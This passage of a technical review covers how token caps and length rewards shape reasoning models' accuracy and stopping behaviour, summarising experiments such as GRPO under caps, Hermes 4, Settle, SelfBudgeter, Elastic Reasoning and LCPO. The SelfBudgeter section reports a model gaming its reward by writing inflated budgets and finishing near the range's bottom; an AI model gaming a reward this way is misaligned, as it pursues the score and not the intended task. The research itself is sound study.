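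Masking truncated attempts shrank the loss by only three points, which is within the noise. So the penalty for zero-reward attempts is not the main cause, and the successes that training reinforces must matter a good deal. The overlength penalty from *DAPO* subtracts an amount from the reward that grows from 0 to 1 over the last 512 tokens before the cap. It made the loss somewhat larger and the gain somewhat smaller.

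Letting truncated attempts answer had by far the biggest effect. Budget forcing at the cap gave each of them up to 120 more tokens for an answer, so a long attempt could still earn a reward. Both the loss and the gain then disappeared. This training gives a model little incentive to finish on time, because it can still answer after the cut-off. When the final test removed budget forcing, the model scored 7.0 percent at 8,000 tokens, about the same as the starting model. Only the cut-off kept it within its budget. The test does not show whether training had improved the answers it could give after a forced ending.

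**Length normalization.** Standard GRPO divides each response's update by its length. This gives tokens in short correct responses more weight than tokens in long ones, and dilutes the penalty on long wrong responses. Dividing by a constant instead changed almost nothing, even though this bias was a plausible cause of the shortening.

**Anchoring** adds a training penalty for drifting away from the starting model's token probabilities. A weak penalty made no difference, but one ten times stronger reduced the loss to 8.6 points and the gain to 23.2.

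Bigger gains at the cap generally went with bigger losses above it, but the ratio of gains to losses varied. Training on artificially cut responses added only 9.3 points at 8,000 tokens and reduced performance by 38.4 points at 64,000.

### Supervised training on finished and cut responses

The last two rows of the table are for models trained with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses. Zavidnyi and colleagues used it to check whether the effect occurs only with reinforcement learning. They trained one model on the starting model's own correct responses that ended naturally within 4,000 tokens. For the other, they took responses that ran past 4,000 tokens, cut the reasoning there, forced an answer and kept those where the answer was right. Both models trained for the same number of steps.

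The model that imitated naturally short responses kept its accuracy at 64,000 tokens (its 4.3-point advantage is within the noise) and did not improve at 8,000. The model that imitated cut responses fell to 40 percent accuracy at 64,000, worse than any GRPO model in the table. The drop can therefore occur without reinforcement learning, and training on short examples is not enough to cause it.

The two sets of examples probably differ in difficulty, although the researchers describe them as differing only in whether the reasoning ends naturally. One set comes from attempts that the starting model could finish quickly, and the other from attempts that it could not. The cut examples also have an end-of-thinking token in the middle of unfinished work, always at about the same position, which GRPO's truncated attempts lack. Imitating the cut examples could teach a model to stop at a certain token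 count. (Nous Research applied the same idea deliberately in its open model Hermes 4, by training on the end token alone.) The similar loss of accuracy does not prove that GRPO works in the same way.

If capped GRPO shortens reasoning mainly by reinforcing short successes, the other model's result is puzzling, because imitating only short successes might be expected to shorten reasoning too. One possible explanation is that GRPO draws new attempts from the updated model at every step, so a slight preference for short solutions can compound over 300 steps and spread to harder problems as the model begins to solve them quickly. By contrast, the supervised examples all came from the starting model. A supervised run that regularly replaced its examples with new short successes would test this.

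### Shorter reasoning or a stopping rule?

If a model has learned to stop early but still reasons as well as before, preventing it from stopping should restore its performance. Zavidnyi and colleagues tested this on the Qwen model trained with a 4,000-token cap. Each time the model finished, the software discarded its answer and made it continue from the word "Wait", up to four times and within a cap of 64,000 tokens.

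The model wrote about 2,600 more tokens per AIME problem, and its accuracy did not change. It gained 2.7 points on science questions and 5.0 on coding. The researchers conclude that training compressed the model's reasoning rather than only teaching the model to stop early.

This evidence is weaker than it first appears, because a strong tendency to stop would produce the same results. Four interventions produced 2,600 extra tokens, or about 650 each, so the model soon closed its reasoning again every time. In total it used perhaps 7,600 tokens, whereas the starting model averaged 27,300. In the paper's worked example, the model has already checked its answer several times before the software intervenes, and after "Wait" it derives the same answer again. The intervention made the model repeat itself, but did not make it spend 20,000 tokens on new approaches, as the starting model may have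 done on the hardest problems.

Results below the training cap are more informative. With a limit of 2,000 tokens, the Qwen model trained at 4,000 solved 17 percent of the AIME problems, while the starting model solved none. Learning only to wrap up near 4,000 tokens would not help a model finish a problem in fewer than 2,000. The model trained at 8,000 solved 24 percent with a limit of 4,000, against 1 percent for the starting model. These results, the responses that ran past the cap, and Nemotron's long coding responses are better explained by shorter reasoning throughout than by a rule tied to a fixed token count.

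With a 64,000-token limit, the trained model scored 30 points lower on AIME than the starting model. Its shorter reasoning therefore left out some of the work needed to solve hard problems, not just wasted words.

### When a tight cap removes the reasoning

Xue and colleagues used much lower caps, from 128 to 4,096 tokens, when training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO to find roots of polynomials. They tested the resulting models on new polynomial problems and on an unfamiliar task, evaluating arithmetic expressions with mixed operations. They ran each test twice, once at the cap used in training and once with 4,096 tokens for every model. The second run rules out the possibility that a model did badly only because the test cut it off.

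Accuracy on polynomial problems peaked with a training cap of 256 tokens and fell slightly at higher caps, while accuracy on the arithmetic task rose steadily with the training cap. Both patterns remained when every model was allowed 4,096 tokens. The figures are averages over three random seeds. The result fits the paper's theory that a tight cap favours a shortcut that works on familiar problems but fails on others.

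During training with caps of 128 and 256 tokens, the average reward stayed near zero for a long time, then began to climb at almost the same moment that response length suddenly dropped. With a 4,096-token cap, responses grew longer throughout training.

When asked for the smallest root of 5*x*³ + 13*x*² + 4*x* − 4, the model trained at 128 tokens gave only the final answer, −2, which was correct. The model trained at 256 wrote that it would factor the polynomial or use numerical methods, then listed the roots as −4, −2 and 1/2. Two of those are wrong, but −2 is the smallest root, so it also got the right answer. The model trained at 4,096 tested candidates one by one, found that −2 works, divided it out and solved the remaining quadratic. Of the three approaches, only this one would carry over to a different problem.

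By contrast, Zavidnyi and colleagues found the largest losses on contest mathematics, which resembled the training data, and smaller ones on unfamiliar science and coding tasks. The size of the loss therefore depends on both how unfamiliar a task is and how much it needs the long reasoning that the cap discouraged.

A smaller comparison in *Athena-Brain Technical Report* (2026) supports the same conclusion. The report describes a robot-control model trained on a mix of tasks under caps of 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. The 4,000-token cap substantially hurt complex reasoning, while the 16,000-token cap improved results with only moderately longer responses. The training also rewarded the model for using fewer tokens, so the cap was not the only thing shortening its responses.

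### Training that keeps paying off beyond the cap

Setlur, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *e3*, tested several open reasoning models on AIME 2025 and found almost no gain from raising the cap from 16,000 tokens to 32,000. They then looked for training conditions that would teach a model to use extra tokens well, so that it would keep improving past its training cap.

Their explanation starts with a simple model of a solver that makes *k* independent attempts within one response, each failing with probability *p*, and always recognizes a correct answer. The response fails with probability *p*ᵏ. If *p* is 0.8, three attempts fail 51 percent of the time and ten attempts fail 11 percent. A model can therefore improve either by making better guesses, which lowers *p*, or by continuing to try, which raises *k*, but only the habit of continuing to try carries over to a larger cap.

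Reinforcement learning can encourage that habit. When a response ends within the cap but gives a wrong answer, the update lowers the probability of every token in it, including the end token. Some of that probability moves to continuing the response, for example with another check that starts with "Wait". Truncation has the opposite effect, since it trains the model to be brief. When Setlur and colleagues removed the updates from wrong answers in a number game, response length and the number of checks stopped growing.

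More attempts help only if the model can tell a good answer from a bad one. In the number game Countdown, a player combines given numbers to reach a target, and checking a solution is much easier than finding one. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on it with caps of 500 to 1,000 tokens kept improving at 8 to 16 times the cap. On multiplication of long numbers, which the same model was poor at checking, 16 times as many tokens raised accuracy by at most 2 percent. When the researchers first taught the model to check its multiplication, longer responses helped there too.

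The choice of cap mattered just as much. Setlur and colleagues trained on the easiest third of their math problems under three caps:

- With 4,000 tokens, the model did best when tested at 4,000, but gained nothing between 8,000 and 32,000. It tended to stop early with a wrong answer.
- With 8,000 tokens, it made the best use of a higher cap.
- With 16,000 tokens, training was noisy, and the model did worse at 16,000 than the one trained at 8,000.

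The difficulty of the training problems also mattered. Under an 8,000-token cap, training on easy problems alone gave better results on AIME 2025 at 32,000 tokens than training on easy, medium and hard problems together, even though AIME problems resemble the hard ones. The starting model's responses to hard problems often exceeded 8,000 tokens, so including those problems penalized long reasoning early in training.

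Their recipe therefore raises difficulty and cap together. At each stage, they choose the smallest workable cap *B* that satisfies

accuracy(2*B*) ≤ 1.2 · accuracy(*B*)

on that stage's problems. If the current model scores 50 percent at 8,000 tokens, for instance, it should score no more than 60 percent at 16,000. The condition picks a cap that already accommodates most of the responses that would succeed. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on easy problems at 8,000 tokens, then on medium and hard ones at 16,000.

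The resulting model kept improving up to 32,000 tokens. It solved 43.8 percent of AIME 2025 problems on the first try, compared with 35.5 percent for the starting model. On another contest, HMMT 2025, it solved 24.7 percent, compared with 22.2 percent. It also scaled better when it stopped on its own than when software inserted "Wait" two to eight times to make it continue.

It is less clear how far such gains can extend. *Reasoning Cache* (Wu, Qu and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with *e3*, puts the limit for this kind of training at about three to four times the training cap. It describes models failing beyond that point either by stopping too early or by continuing into text much longer than any they saw in training and becoming repetitive.

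Their own method avoids the problem by never letting a single stretch of reasoning get that long. The model reasons for a limited number of tokens, writes a summary of one or two paragraphs, discards the reasoning and starts again from the summary. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way with a 16,000-token budget scored 40 percent on a later HMMT contest with 16,000 tokens and nearly 70 percent with 512,000. This improvement is not evidence that the model learned when to stop, because the software sets the number of rounds and total length therefore grows with whatever budget the operator chooses.

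### Do the results conflict?

The findings conflict less than they seem to, because the papers make different comparisons. Setlur and colleagues mainly compare a trained model's performance above its training cap with its performance at the cap. By that standard, the Qwen model that Zavidnyi and colleagues trained at 4,000 tokens also improved, by about 12 points. Nearly all of that gain came by 16,000 tokens, four times the cap, which matches the three-to-four-fold limit in *Reasoning Cache*. But the same model counts as a failure compared with the starting model, which kept improving for much longer as the limit rose.

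The results still differ, since the *e3* model ended up ahead of its starting model and all 18 of the capped models ended up behind theirs. Truncation is probably the reason. The *e3* recipe picks caps that most successful responses fit under, whereas the other experiment used caps that cut most responses off. The *e3* rule can also be applied to the datasets in the ablations. On DeepScaleR, only 21 percent of the starting Qwen model's responses finished within 8,000 tokens, while 77 percent were correct at 64,000. Accuracy therefore rose more than 3.6-fold over three doublings, an average of over 50 percent per doubling, so a cap of 8,000 was almost certainly too small by the rule. On GSM8K, 76 percent finished within 8,000 tokens and 92 percent were correct at 64,000, so the same cap came much closer to satisfying the rule.

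As this account predicts, the GSM8K run's accuracy on AIME rose from 20.7 percent at its 8,000-token training cap to 52.7 percent at 16,000 tokens and 72.0 percent at 64,000. The DeepScaleR run used the same model, cap and algorithm but was trained on different problems. Its accuracy rose only from 50.4 to 56.5 percent, so the training problems account for the difference in how much the model gained from extra tokens.

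But truncation frequency cannot be the whole explanation. When the model had a chance to answer after being truncated, it still ran past the cap on most responses and lost almost nothing at 64,000 tokens. Strong anchoring reduced the loss without any change in the problems or the cap. Masking removed the direct penalty on truncated attempts, but most of the loss remained. The loss is better explained by which responses earn a reward. If almost all the rewarded responses are short because the cap has excluded the long ones, the model's responses become short. Frequent truncation is the usual cause, and a developer can measure it before training begins.

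GSM8K and DeepScaleR differ in difficulty as well as length. Easy problems leave a model less to learn, so the GSM8K run may have preserved the starting model's habits partly because it changed the model less. Its gain of only 11.6 points at the training cap is consistent with this. The *e3* recipe is meant to address this by moving on to harder problems under a higher cap, but nobody has yet applied it to the models and caps in the budget internalization experiments.

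### Alternating between capped and uncapped training

At least one developer of much larger models has noticed a similar problem. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the Kimi Team's technical report on a trillion-parameter open model, describes "length-overfitting", in which models trained under rigid budgets often fail to use additional tokens at inference and fall back on truncated patterns of reasoning. The report gives no measurements of the effect.

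Their remedy, called Toggle, switches between two kinds of training every *m* steps. In one phase, the model can use the full token limit, and correct answers receive the ordinary reward. In the other, each problem has its own budget, and a correct answer that exceeds it receives no reward. This budget applies only if the model's average accuracy on the problem has reached a threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, for example, an over-budget correct answer would receive no reward on a problem the model solves in seven of eight attempts, but the full reward on one it solves in three of eight.

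The developers set the budget at a chosen percentile of the lengths of the model's correct responses, measured once at the start. Toggle therefore pushes the model toward shorter responses on problems it often solves, while still rewarding long solutions to problems it finds hard. Both features address the weakness found in the capped experiments.

The Kimi Team applied Toggle to an earlier model, K2 Thinking, and cut its output by 25 to 30 percent on average with a negligible effect on performance. When training used only mathematics and programming, responses to science and general-knowledge questions also became shorter, with slight losses in accuracy. These results show that Toggle saves tokens at the usual limits, but not whether it preserves the benefit of higher limits, because the report does not compare the accuracy of models trained with Toggle and with a fixed budget across a range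 of caps.

### How far the evidence reaches

The detailed measurements come from models with at most about five billion active parameters, and mostly from mathematics. All the reinforcement learning used GRPO or a close variant. Zavidnyi and colleagues used three seeds for their main AIME comparison, but only one for each of the ablations, the supervised controls, and the science and coding results. They also deliberately set tight caps, so a developer whose cap cuts off only a few percent of attempts should expect an effect closer to that in the GSM8K run, or a milder one.

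Within these limits, no intervention kept both the full gain at the training cap and the starting model's accuracy at 64,000 tokens. Stating the true budget in the training prompts did not prevent the loss of accuracy at 64,000 tokens either. Zavidnyi and colleagues suggest training under several caps and retaining long successful responses, but they have not yet tested whether this would preserve both the gain and the accuracy.

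## Training the decision to stop

In the experiments with fixed caps, models learned about stopping only indirectly, by being rewarded for some attempts and not others. A developer can instead directly train the model when to produce the end-of-thinking token, or have software insert the token and train the model to answer well afterwards. The prompts in the experiments below don't state a budget, so the model has to decide when to stop based on the question and the text it has written so far.

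### Stopping at a fixed token count

Nous Research first trained its 14-billion-parameter Hermes 4 model on example responses of at most 16,000 tokens, but these examples alone did not teach the model to stop within that limit. On LiveCodeBench, 60 percent of its responses filled the 40,960-token context window before the model finished reasoning. Similarly, training Qwen to imitate naturally short responses did not help it finish under a tight cap.

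*Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin et al., 2025) describes a second stage that trained the model to decide when to stop. The researchers gave the model about 300,000 prompts, mostly on science and programming, and kept responses that had not finished by 30,000 tokens. If the model was still reasoning at 30,000 tokens, they inserted the end-of-thinking token there and had it write an answer. They then trained only on the two tokens that end the thinking and the response. The 30,000 tokens of reasoning served as context, but training did not make them more or less likely. The researchers also mixed in ordinary examples from the first stage.

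They had first tried a limit of 20,000 tokens, using 10,709 cut responses. They trained on only the closing tokens in one run and on the whole response in another. A control run replaced the cut responses with ordinary examples. Each cell below gives the percentage of responses that never closed their reasoning, then the accuracy.

| Second-stage training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
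|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 / 55.0 | 25.9 / 48.7 | 18.2 / 57.4 | 60.0 / 28.6 |
| Closing tokens at 30,000 | 0.1 / 55.4 | 0.1 / 46.8 | 0.2 / 60.2 | 0.1 / 42.5 |
| Closing tokens at 20,000 | 0.6 / 35.4 | 0.4 / 27.3 | 0.4 / 55.7 | 0.5 / 41.8 |
| Whole responses cut at 20,000 | 34.0 / 51.3 | 34.9 / 41.7 | 49.6 / 44.3 | 39.7 / 33.6 |
| Ordinary examples (control) | 15.1 / 56.5 | 17.6 / 44.0 | 30.0 / 52.6 | 24.2 / 46.0 |

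(The report counts a response as unfinished at 40,960 tokens including the prompt for the 30,000-token run, and at 32,768 output tokens for the others. It gives the same starting rates under both definitions, so one label may be wrong.)

Training on the closing tokens nearly eliminated unfinished reasoning. Accuracy fell only slightly at 30,000 tokens, but at 20,000 it fell by about 20 points on each AIME contest. The gain on LiveCodeBench is harder to attribute to stopping, because the control run gained more without any cut responses. Teknium and colleagues suspect a bug in their first-stage training software. They also note that all the second-stage runs in the 20,000-token experiment included some reasoning examples of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens.

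Training on entire responses that had been cut short made the problem worse on three of the four tests. These responses often contained loops and garbled text. The researchers think the model learned to produce phrases that lead to more reasoning, such as a repeated "Alternatively". Each example also had only one token that taught the model to stop thinking, but up to 20,000 that taught it to continue.

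### Whether the model learned to count

Teknium and colleagues write that the model essentially learned to count tokens and stop after N. Comparing the two limits gives this some support. Moving the inserted token from position 30,000 to 20,000 lowered AIME 2024 accuracy from 55.4 to 35.4 percent, so the position used in training must affect where the model stops.

The published results give only the unfinished rates and accuracies, not the lengths at which responses ended. If the model counts tokens, many responses would end at around 30,000 tokens. But a model that becomes more likely to stop anywhere past, say, 18,000 tokens could produce the same rates. Training does little to prevent this behavior, because only the ordinary examples teach the model to continue, and few of those run past 16,000 tokens. The reasoning tokens in the cut responses don't contribute to the update, so they don't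 discourage stopping at 25,000.

The loss at 20,000 tokens raises the same doubt. A model that stopped at exactly 20,000 tokens would keep every correct answer it used to reach by then. It would lose 20 points only if at least a fifth of all its AIME responses had previously been correct but longer than 20,000 tokens. That is possible for contest problems, but stopping too early would also explain the loss. Cutting off the original model's thinking at 20,000 tokens and asking for an answer would show how much accuracy is lost to the limit alone.

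A third possibility is that the model learned to recognize reasoning that is not making progress. Every cut response came from a problem the model had failed to finish in 30,000 tokens, and many responses in the earlier set were repetitive. Position and repetition occurred together in training, so the model could have used either as a cue to stop.

Other models have tracked length poorly. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), researchers asked the reasoning model R1 to think for about a given number of tokens and to keep careful track. Raising that number from 2,000 to 32,000 lengthened its responses by only about 5 percent. Muennighoff and colleagues had a model count down its remaining reasoning steps, and it sometimes continued past zero into negative numbers. Hermes 4 had an easier task because its limit never changed and it did not have to read a number, so these failures are only weak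 evidence against the counting claim.

A test further from 30,000 tokens would help, but raising the cap is not enough, because 99.9 percent of responses have already closed their reasoning by 40,960. Three other tests would be more informative:

- Software could suppress the end-of-thinking token at 30,000 and let the model continue to 60,000. If the model learned to stop at any point past 30,000, it should keep trying to stop. If it learned a narrow window around 30,000, the probability of stopping should fall again.
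- A 20,000-token prompt would separate two kinds of count. A model that relies on its position in the whole text would stop after about 10,000 tokens of thinking, and one that counts thinking tokens would stop after 30,000.
- Researchers could compare repetitive reasoning at 10,000 tokens with productive reasoning at 30,000. A model that counts should stop only in the second case.

### Stopping when the answer has settled

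A model could instead stop when further reasoning no longer changes its answer. Reasoning models appear to often continue past that point, so stopping there would save tokens. *Concise-9B* (2026) tested a model on two problem sets with up to 32,000 tokens of thinking. The answer settled before the thinking ended in 88 percent of responses on one set and 83 percent on the other. In half of all responses, it settled within the first 36 percent of the thinking. Wrong answers often settled early too, so a settled answer isn't necessarily correct.

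Brown, Fu and Russell (2026), in *Settle*, train a model to recognize the point in a response after which the answer no longer changes. They start with 1,000 responses from Qwen3-4B to 50 math problems. At up to 40 places in each response, such as paragraph breaks, they insert the end-of-thinking token into a copy and ask for a short answer. They label a place "stop" if the answers there and at all later places match the answer at the end of the recorded reasoning, and "continue" otherwise.

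In one example, the correct answer is 107 degrees. The model first gives it at 1,235 tokens, then changes to 106, and returns to 107 at 1,573 tokens. The label is "continue" at 1,235 tokens and "stop" from 1,573 onward. The model's own answers determine the labels, so a wrong answer that never changes is also labeled "stop".

Let *p*ⱼ be the probability of the end-of-thinking token at place *j*, and let *y*ⱼ be 1 for "stop" and 0 for "continue". Training minimizes

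−Σⱼ [*w* · *y*ⱼ · log *p*ⱼ + (1 − *y*ⱼ) · log(1 − *p*ⱼ)] + *λ* · (drift from the starting model at all other positions)

The weight *w* controls how readily the model stops. Suppose the answer has settled in 90 percent of cases that the model cannot distinguish. With *w* = 1, the best stopping probability is 0.9. With *w* = 0.1, the paper's main setting, it is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.1), or about 0.47. Without the drift term, accuracy fell to 0.03 percent because the model repeated closing tokens or gave no answer.

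Software cut off the training responses at 8,192 tokens, so a test at 16,384 allows twice the training limit. The table compares the starting model with the trained model on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems. When a response reached the cap, the model could still give an answer.

| Inference cap | Accuracy | Mean tokens | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 92.9% → 92.8% | 4,172 → 2,650 | 36.5% |
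| 16,384 | 95.2% → 94.7% | 4,829 → 2,904 | 39.9% |

When the cap doubled from 8,192 to 16,384 tokens, the trained model's mean length rose by 254 tokens and its accuracy by 1.9 points. The starting model's mean length rose by 657 tokens and its accuracy by 2.3 points. Since each response could add at most 8,192 tokens, at least 3 percent of the trained model's responses must have continued past the old cap, so the model had not learned a fixed limit at 8,192. Its accuracy also improved nearly as much as the starting model's.

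Lowering the starting model's cap also saves tokens but reduces accuracy much more. With a cap of 4,096, the starting model used 3,115 tokens on average and scored 87.7 percent, even when forced to answer at the cut-off. The trained model scored 94.7 percent with 2,904 tokens. A cap shortens only the longest responses, which tend to be the ones that need the extra tokens. Brown and colleagues also trained a model to imitate the same responses, shortened to the point where the answer settled. That model scored 87.5 percent with about 2,350 tokens, whereas their method with a higher *w* scored 93.6 percent at the same length.

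They also checked whether the model was simply more likely to stop as the text got longer. They compared pairs of unfinished responses with the same token count, where only one had settled on the correct answer. The trained model gave the correct response the higher stopping probability 81 percent of the time, and the starting model did so 51 percent of the time, which is about chance. When the pairs weren't matched on exact length, the trained model's figure was 84 percent in the first 1,024 tokens and 68 percent between 8,192 and 16,384. Its stopping probability therefore still distinguishes responses that have settled on the correct answer beyond the training length, but less reliably.

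The training cap of 8,192 tokens also affects the labels. About 46 percent of the training responses reached the cap, and for these, the "final" answer is the one the model would have given at that point. If an answer stayed the same from token 6,000 to the cap but would have changed at token 12,000, the response would still be labeled "stop" from token 6,000. Probably few labels were wrong for this reason, since only about 3 percent of the "stop" labels were for answers that stayed wrong to the end.

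The method is less reliable on other problems. With the same setting, accuracy fell by 2.6 points on AMC, a high-school math contest, and by 3.7 on Minerva, a set of technical problems, but rose by 3.8 on OlympiadBench. On a set of harder development problems, accuracy fell from 85.6 to 80.5 percent. A smaller *w* of 0.025 limited that loss to one point, but saved only 8 percent of tokens on AMC. A stopping rule tuned on moderately difficult problems can stop too early on hard ones, even when it depends on content rather than token count.

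### Adjusting length to difficulty

Xiang, Blagden and colleagues (2025), in *Just Enough Thinking*, use reinforcement learning to make responses shorter on easy problems. The aim resembles what commercial services call adaptive thinking. For each attempt, the reward is

(1 if correct, otherwise 0) − *β* · length · max(solve rate, 1/*K*)

where *K* is the number of attempts at the problem and the solve rate is the share that succeeded. Extra tokens cost the most on problems that the model always solves.

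When all attempts at a problem are right, or all are wrong, this formula gives them rewards that differ only by length. The usual form of GRPO divides by the standard deviation of those rewards, which cancels the size of the length penalty. Training on a problem that the model never solves would therefore push it toward shorter responses about as strongly as training on an easy one. When some attempts are right and others are wrong, the penalty is tiny beside the reward for a correct answer. With the paper's *β* of 10⁻⁷, even 10,000 tokens reduce the reward by at most 0.001.

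In tests, responses were longer on harder problems. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with a 16,384-token window used about 500 tokens on the easiest MATH-500 problems and nearly 3,000 on the hardest. But Xiang and colleagues tested only caps from 512 to 4,096 tokens, well below the training window, so their results cannot show what happens when the cap exceeds it.

The low caps also favour the trained models in the accuracy comparison. With a cap of 4,096 tokens, a model trained with an 8,000-token window scored 24 percent on AIME, and the starting model scored 22 percent. The starting model averaged 3,906 tokens per response, so the cap probably cut off nearly all its responses. With a higher cap for both, the starting model might well have overtaken the trained one.

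The training window affected length even with the adaptive penalty. The researchers trained two versions of another model, one with a window of 8,000 tokens and one with 4,000, and tested both at a cap of 4,096. The 8,000-token version averaged 3,331 tokens on AIME and the 4,000-token version averaged 2,740, with almost equal accuracy. This suggests that length still did not depend on difficulty alone.

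### Letting the model set its own budget

In *SelfBudgeter* (2025), Li, Dong and colleagues have the model write a token budget before its solution. They first fine-tune it on responses labelled with their actual lengths. Reinforcement learning then rewards correct answers, penalizes budgets larger than the starting model needed for a correct answer, and rewards solutions whose length is close to the budget. The permitted deviation is *α* times the budget, and *α* falls from 6.0 to 0.1 during training.

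The shrinking tolerance addresses a way of gaming the reward. A correct answer earns the most when it uses as little of the permitted range as possible. With a fixed, loose tolerance, the model learned to output inflated budgets and then finish near the bottom of the range. When the tolerance was fixed but tight, the budgets quickly converged to the model's existing response lengths, and the model stopped exploring better ones.

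The final 1.5-billion-parameter model cut mean length on AIME 2025 from 14,444 to 4,288 tokens, while accuracy fell from 22.2 to 21.1 percent. On MATH-500, mean length fell from 5,327 to 2,327 tokens and accuracy rose by 3.5 points. The training cap of 32,000 tokens was far above these averages, so it probably contributed little to the shortening.

For one version of the model, about 96 percent of solutions to MATH problems were within 50 percent of the budget the model had written. This alone does not show that the budget controls the length, because the model might simply be predicting how long its solution will be. To check, Li and colleagues filled in the budget themselves, with values from 50 to 2,000 tokens. Solution length rose moderately with the budget, so the budget does have an effect, but harder problems got longer solutions at the same budget. Evidently, length also depends on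 the problem, and the model does not treat the budget as a strict limit.

This test used budgets that the model had not chosen. The paper reports no comparison across inference caps.

### Leaving the limit outside the model

Elastic Reasoning is a method for models whose thinking will sometimes be cut off. In *Scalable Chain of Thoughts via Elastic Reasoning* (2025), Xu, Dong and colleagues divide the token budget into a part for thinking and a part for the solution. If the model uses up the thinking part, budget forcing ends its thinking, and it still has its full solution budget. They trained the model using GRPO with the same split and cutoff, always allowing 1,000 tokens for each part.

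As in the earlier capped experiment that let truncated attempts answer, training gives the model little incentive to end its thinking in time. But it does encourage the model to produce useful results early and to write a good solution from incomplete reasoning.

The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter math model for 200 steps and tested it on AIME 2024 at several thinking budgets. They also used one model for the thinking and the other for the solution, to see which part had improved. The table shows accuracy in percent, with a solution budget of 1,000 tokens throughout.

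| Thinking by | Solution by | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Starting model | 2.1 | 4.8 | 12.5 | 20.0 |
| Trained model | Starting model | 3.5 | 7.9 | 20.6 | 24.0 |
| Starting model | Trained model | 10.8 | 14.2 | 21.9 | 26.4 |
| Trained model | Trained model | 13.5 | 17.5 | 24.8 | 27.9 |

The trained model did better at every budget, including the three it had not trained with. At 500 tokens, most of the improvement came from writing better solutions, but at 2,000, better thinking contributed nearly as much. A second round of training with 3,000 thinking tokens slightly lowered accuracy at all four budgets.

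A larger model, trained on programming for only 30 steps, also solved more problems as its budget grew. It solved 37.3 percent of LiveCodeBench problems with 1,000 thinking tokens, 47.0 percent with 4,000 and 58.4 percent with no cutoff. Before this training, the model solved 58.1 percent with no cutoff, but less than 10 percent when its total budget was below 4,000 tokens.

When its thinking was not cut off, the programming model averaged 11,145 tokens per response, so it had clearly not learned to stop at the 1,000-token thinking limit used in training. Its responses were still 37 percent shorter than the starting model's 17,815 tokens, probably because training had favoured reasoning that reached useful results early. On AIME 2024, the math model's uncut responses were 32 percent shorter than its starting model's, but its accuracy was lower, at 35 percent compared with 41 percent.

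The earlier experiment with forced answers gave broadly similar results at high caps. Elastic Reasoning improved accuracy at low budgets as well, but its tests kept the forced ending, which the earlier experiment removed.

### What happens when the cap moves

| Stopping signal | If the cap rises | If the cap falls | Highest cap tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token count (Hermes 4) | Thinking still ends near 30,000 tokens | Cut off whenever the cap comes first | 40,960, about 1.4 times the trained count |
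| Settled answer (Settle) | Only responses that had not settled get longer | More responses are cut off before settling | 16,384, twice the training cap |
| External cut (Elastic Reasoning) | Thinking continues to its natural end | The model answers from less reasoning | 24,000 for the math model, 12 times the training total |

The evidence for the first prediction is the weakest. Hermes 4 almost always stopped below the higher cap, but without response lengths, we can't tell whether it stopped near 30,000 tokens. Settle's prediction held when the cap doubled, but one doubling on MATH-500 is a mild test because most responses already finished under the lower cap. The evidence for Elastic Reasoning covers the widest range, and it shows most clearly that the model depends on the cut-off to keep its responses short.

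The signals also fail in different ways. A count can end a proof that was still making progress, and raising the cap will not prevent this. A settled-answer rule can give that proof more time, but it sets no upper limit, so a model that keeps changing its answer continues until something else stops it. An external cut lets the operator choose a new limit for each request without retraining, but the operator has to keep enforcing one.

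An operator could combine the last two by letting the model stop when its answer settles and cutting off its thinking at a hard limit if it doesn't. Brown and colleagues come close to testing this when they force an answer at the limit, but they did not train their model to answer from unfinished reasoning. On MATH-500, forcing an answer at 16,384 tokens raised the trained model's accuracy only from 94.38 to 94.73 percent. It would probably matter more on problems where answers rarely settle.

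## Budgets stated in the prompt

A model can see a budget stated in its prompt, unlike a hidden cap, but it has to learn what the number means before it can use it to pace its reasoning.

Without such training, the number has little effect. Zavidnyi and colleagues gave the starting Qwen3.5-4B model AIME problems with the sentence "You have a N-token reasoning budget", where N was 4,000 or 16,000, while the software allowed 64,000 tokens. The model averaged 27,300 tokens without the sentence and 23,400 with either number. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) also reports that several techniques controlled length poorly in models without this training, including adding "Think for up to n tokens" after the question.

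### Rewarding a model for meeting its target

LCPO makes the reward depend on the number in the prompt. Aggarwal and Welleck started from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model that had already trained on mathematics with a 24,000-token context. To each of about 40,000 math problems they appended "Think for N tokens", with *N* drawn uniformly from 100 to 4,000. After 700 steps of GRPO they had L1-Exact, whose reward is

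*r* = 𝟙[correct] − *α* · |*N* − *n*|

Here 𝟙[correct] is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, *N* is the target number of tokens, *n* is the number the model generated, and *α* = 0.0003 is the penalty per token of deviation from *N*.

With a target of 1,000 tokens, a correct answer of 1,500 tokens scores 1 − 0.0003 × 500 = 0.85. At exactly 1,000 tokens, a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0.

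At this setting, missing the target by 1,000 tokens lowers the reward by 0.3, as much as a drop of 30 percentage points in accuracy. Suppose the target is 500 tokens, and thinking for 2,500 would raise the chance of a right answer from 20 to 60 percent. The expected gain of 0.4 is smaller than the penalty of 0.6, so the model does better to stop on target. If the chance rose to 90 percent, the gain would be 0.7 and the model would do better to overrun. The penalty also applies to responses shorter than the target. A correct answer of 1,000 tokens on a target of 3,600 scores 0.22, so L1-Exact learns to continue after it could have finished.

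Users more often want a ceiling than an exact length. Aggarwal and Welleck therefore trained L1-Exact for another 120 steps to produce L1-Max, with the reward

*r* = 𝟙[correct] · clip(*α* · (*N* − *n*) + *δ*, 0, 1)

The clip function keeps the value between 0 and 1, and *δ* = 0.5 is the reward for a correct answer whose length is exactly the limit. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, a correct answer scores 0.62 at 600 tokens, 0.5 at 1,000 and 0.35 at 1,500. A wrong answer scores 0 at any length. The penalty is gradual because a hard cut-off would leave GRPO with fewer differences in score to learn from.

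A correct answer gets the maximum reward of 1 if it is at least 1,667 tokens under the limit. With a limit of 3,600 tokens, for example, correct answers of 1,900 and 900 tokens score the same. A correct answer that exceeds the limit by 1,667 tokens or more scores 0, the same as a wrong answer.

### How closely L1 keeps to its target

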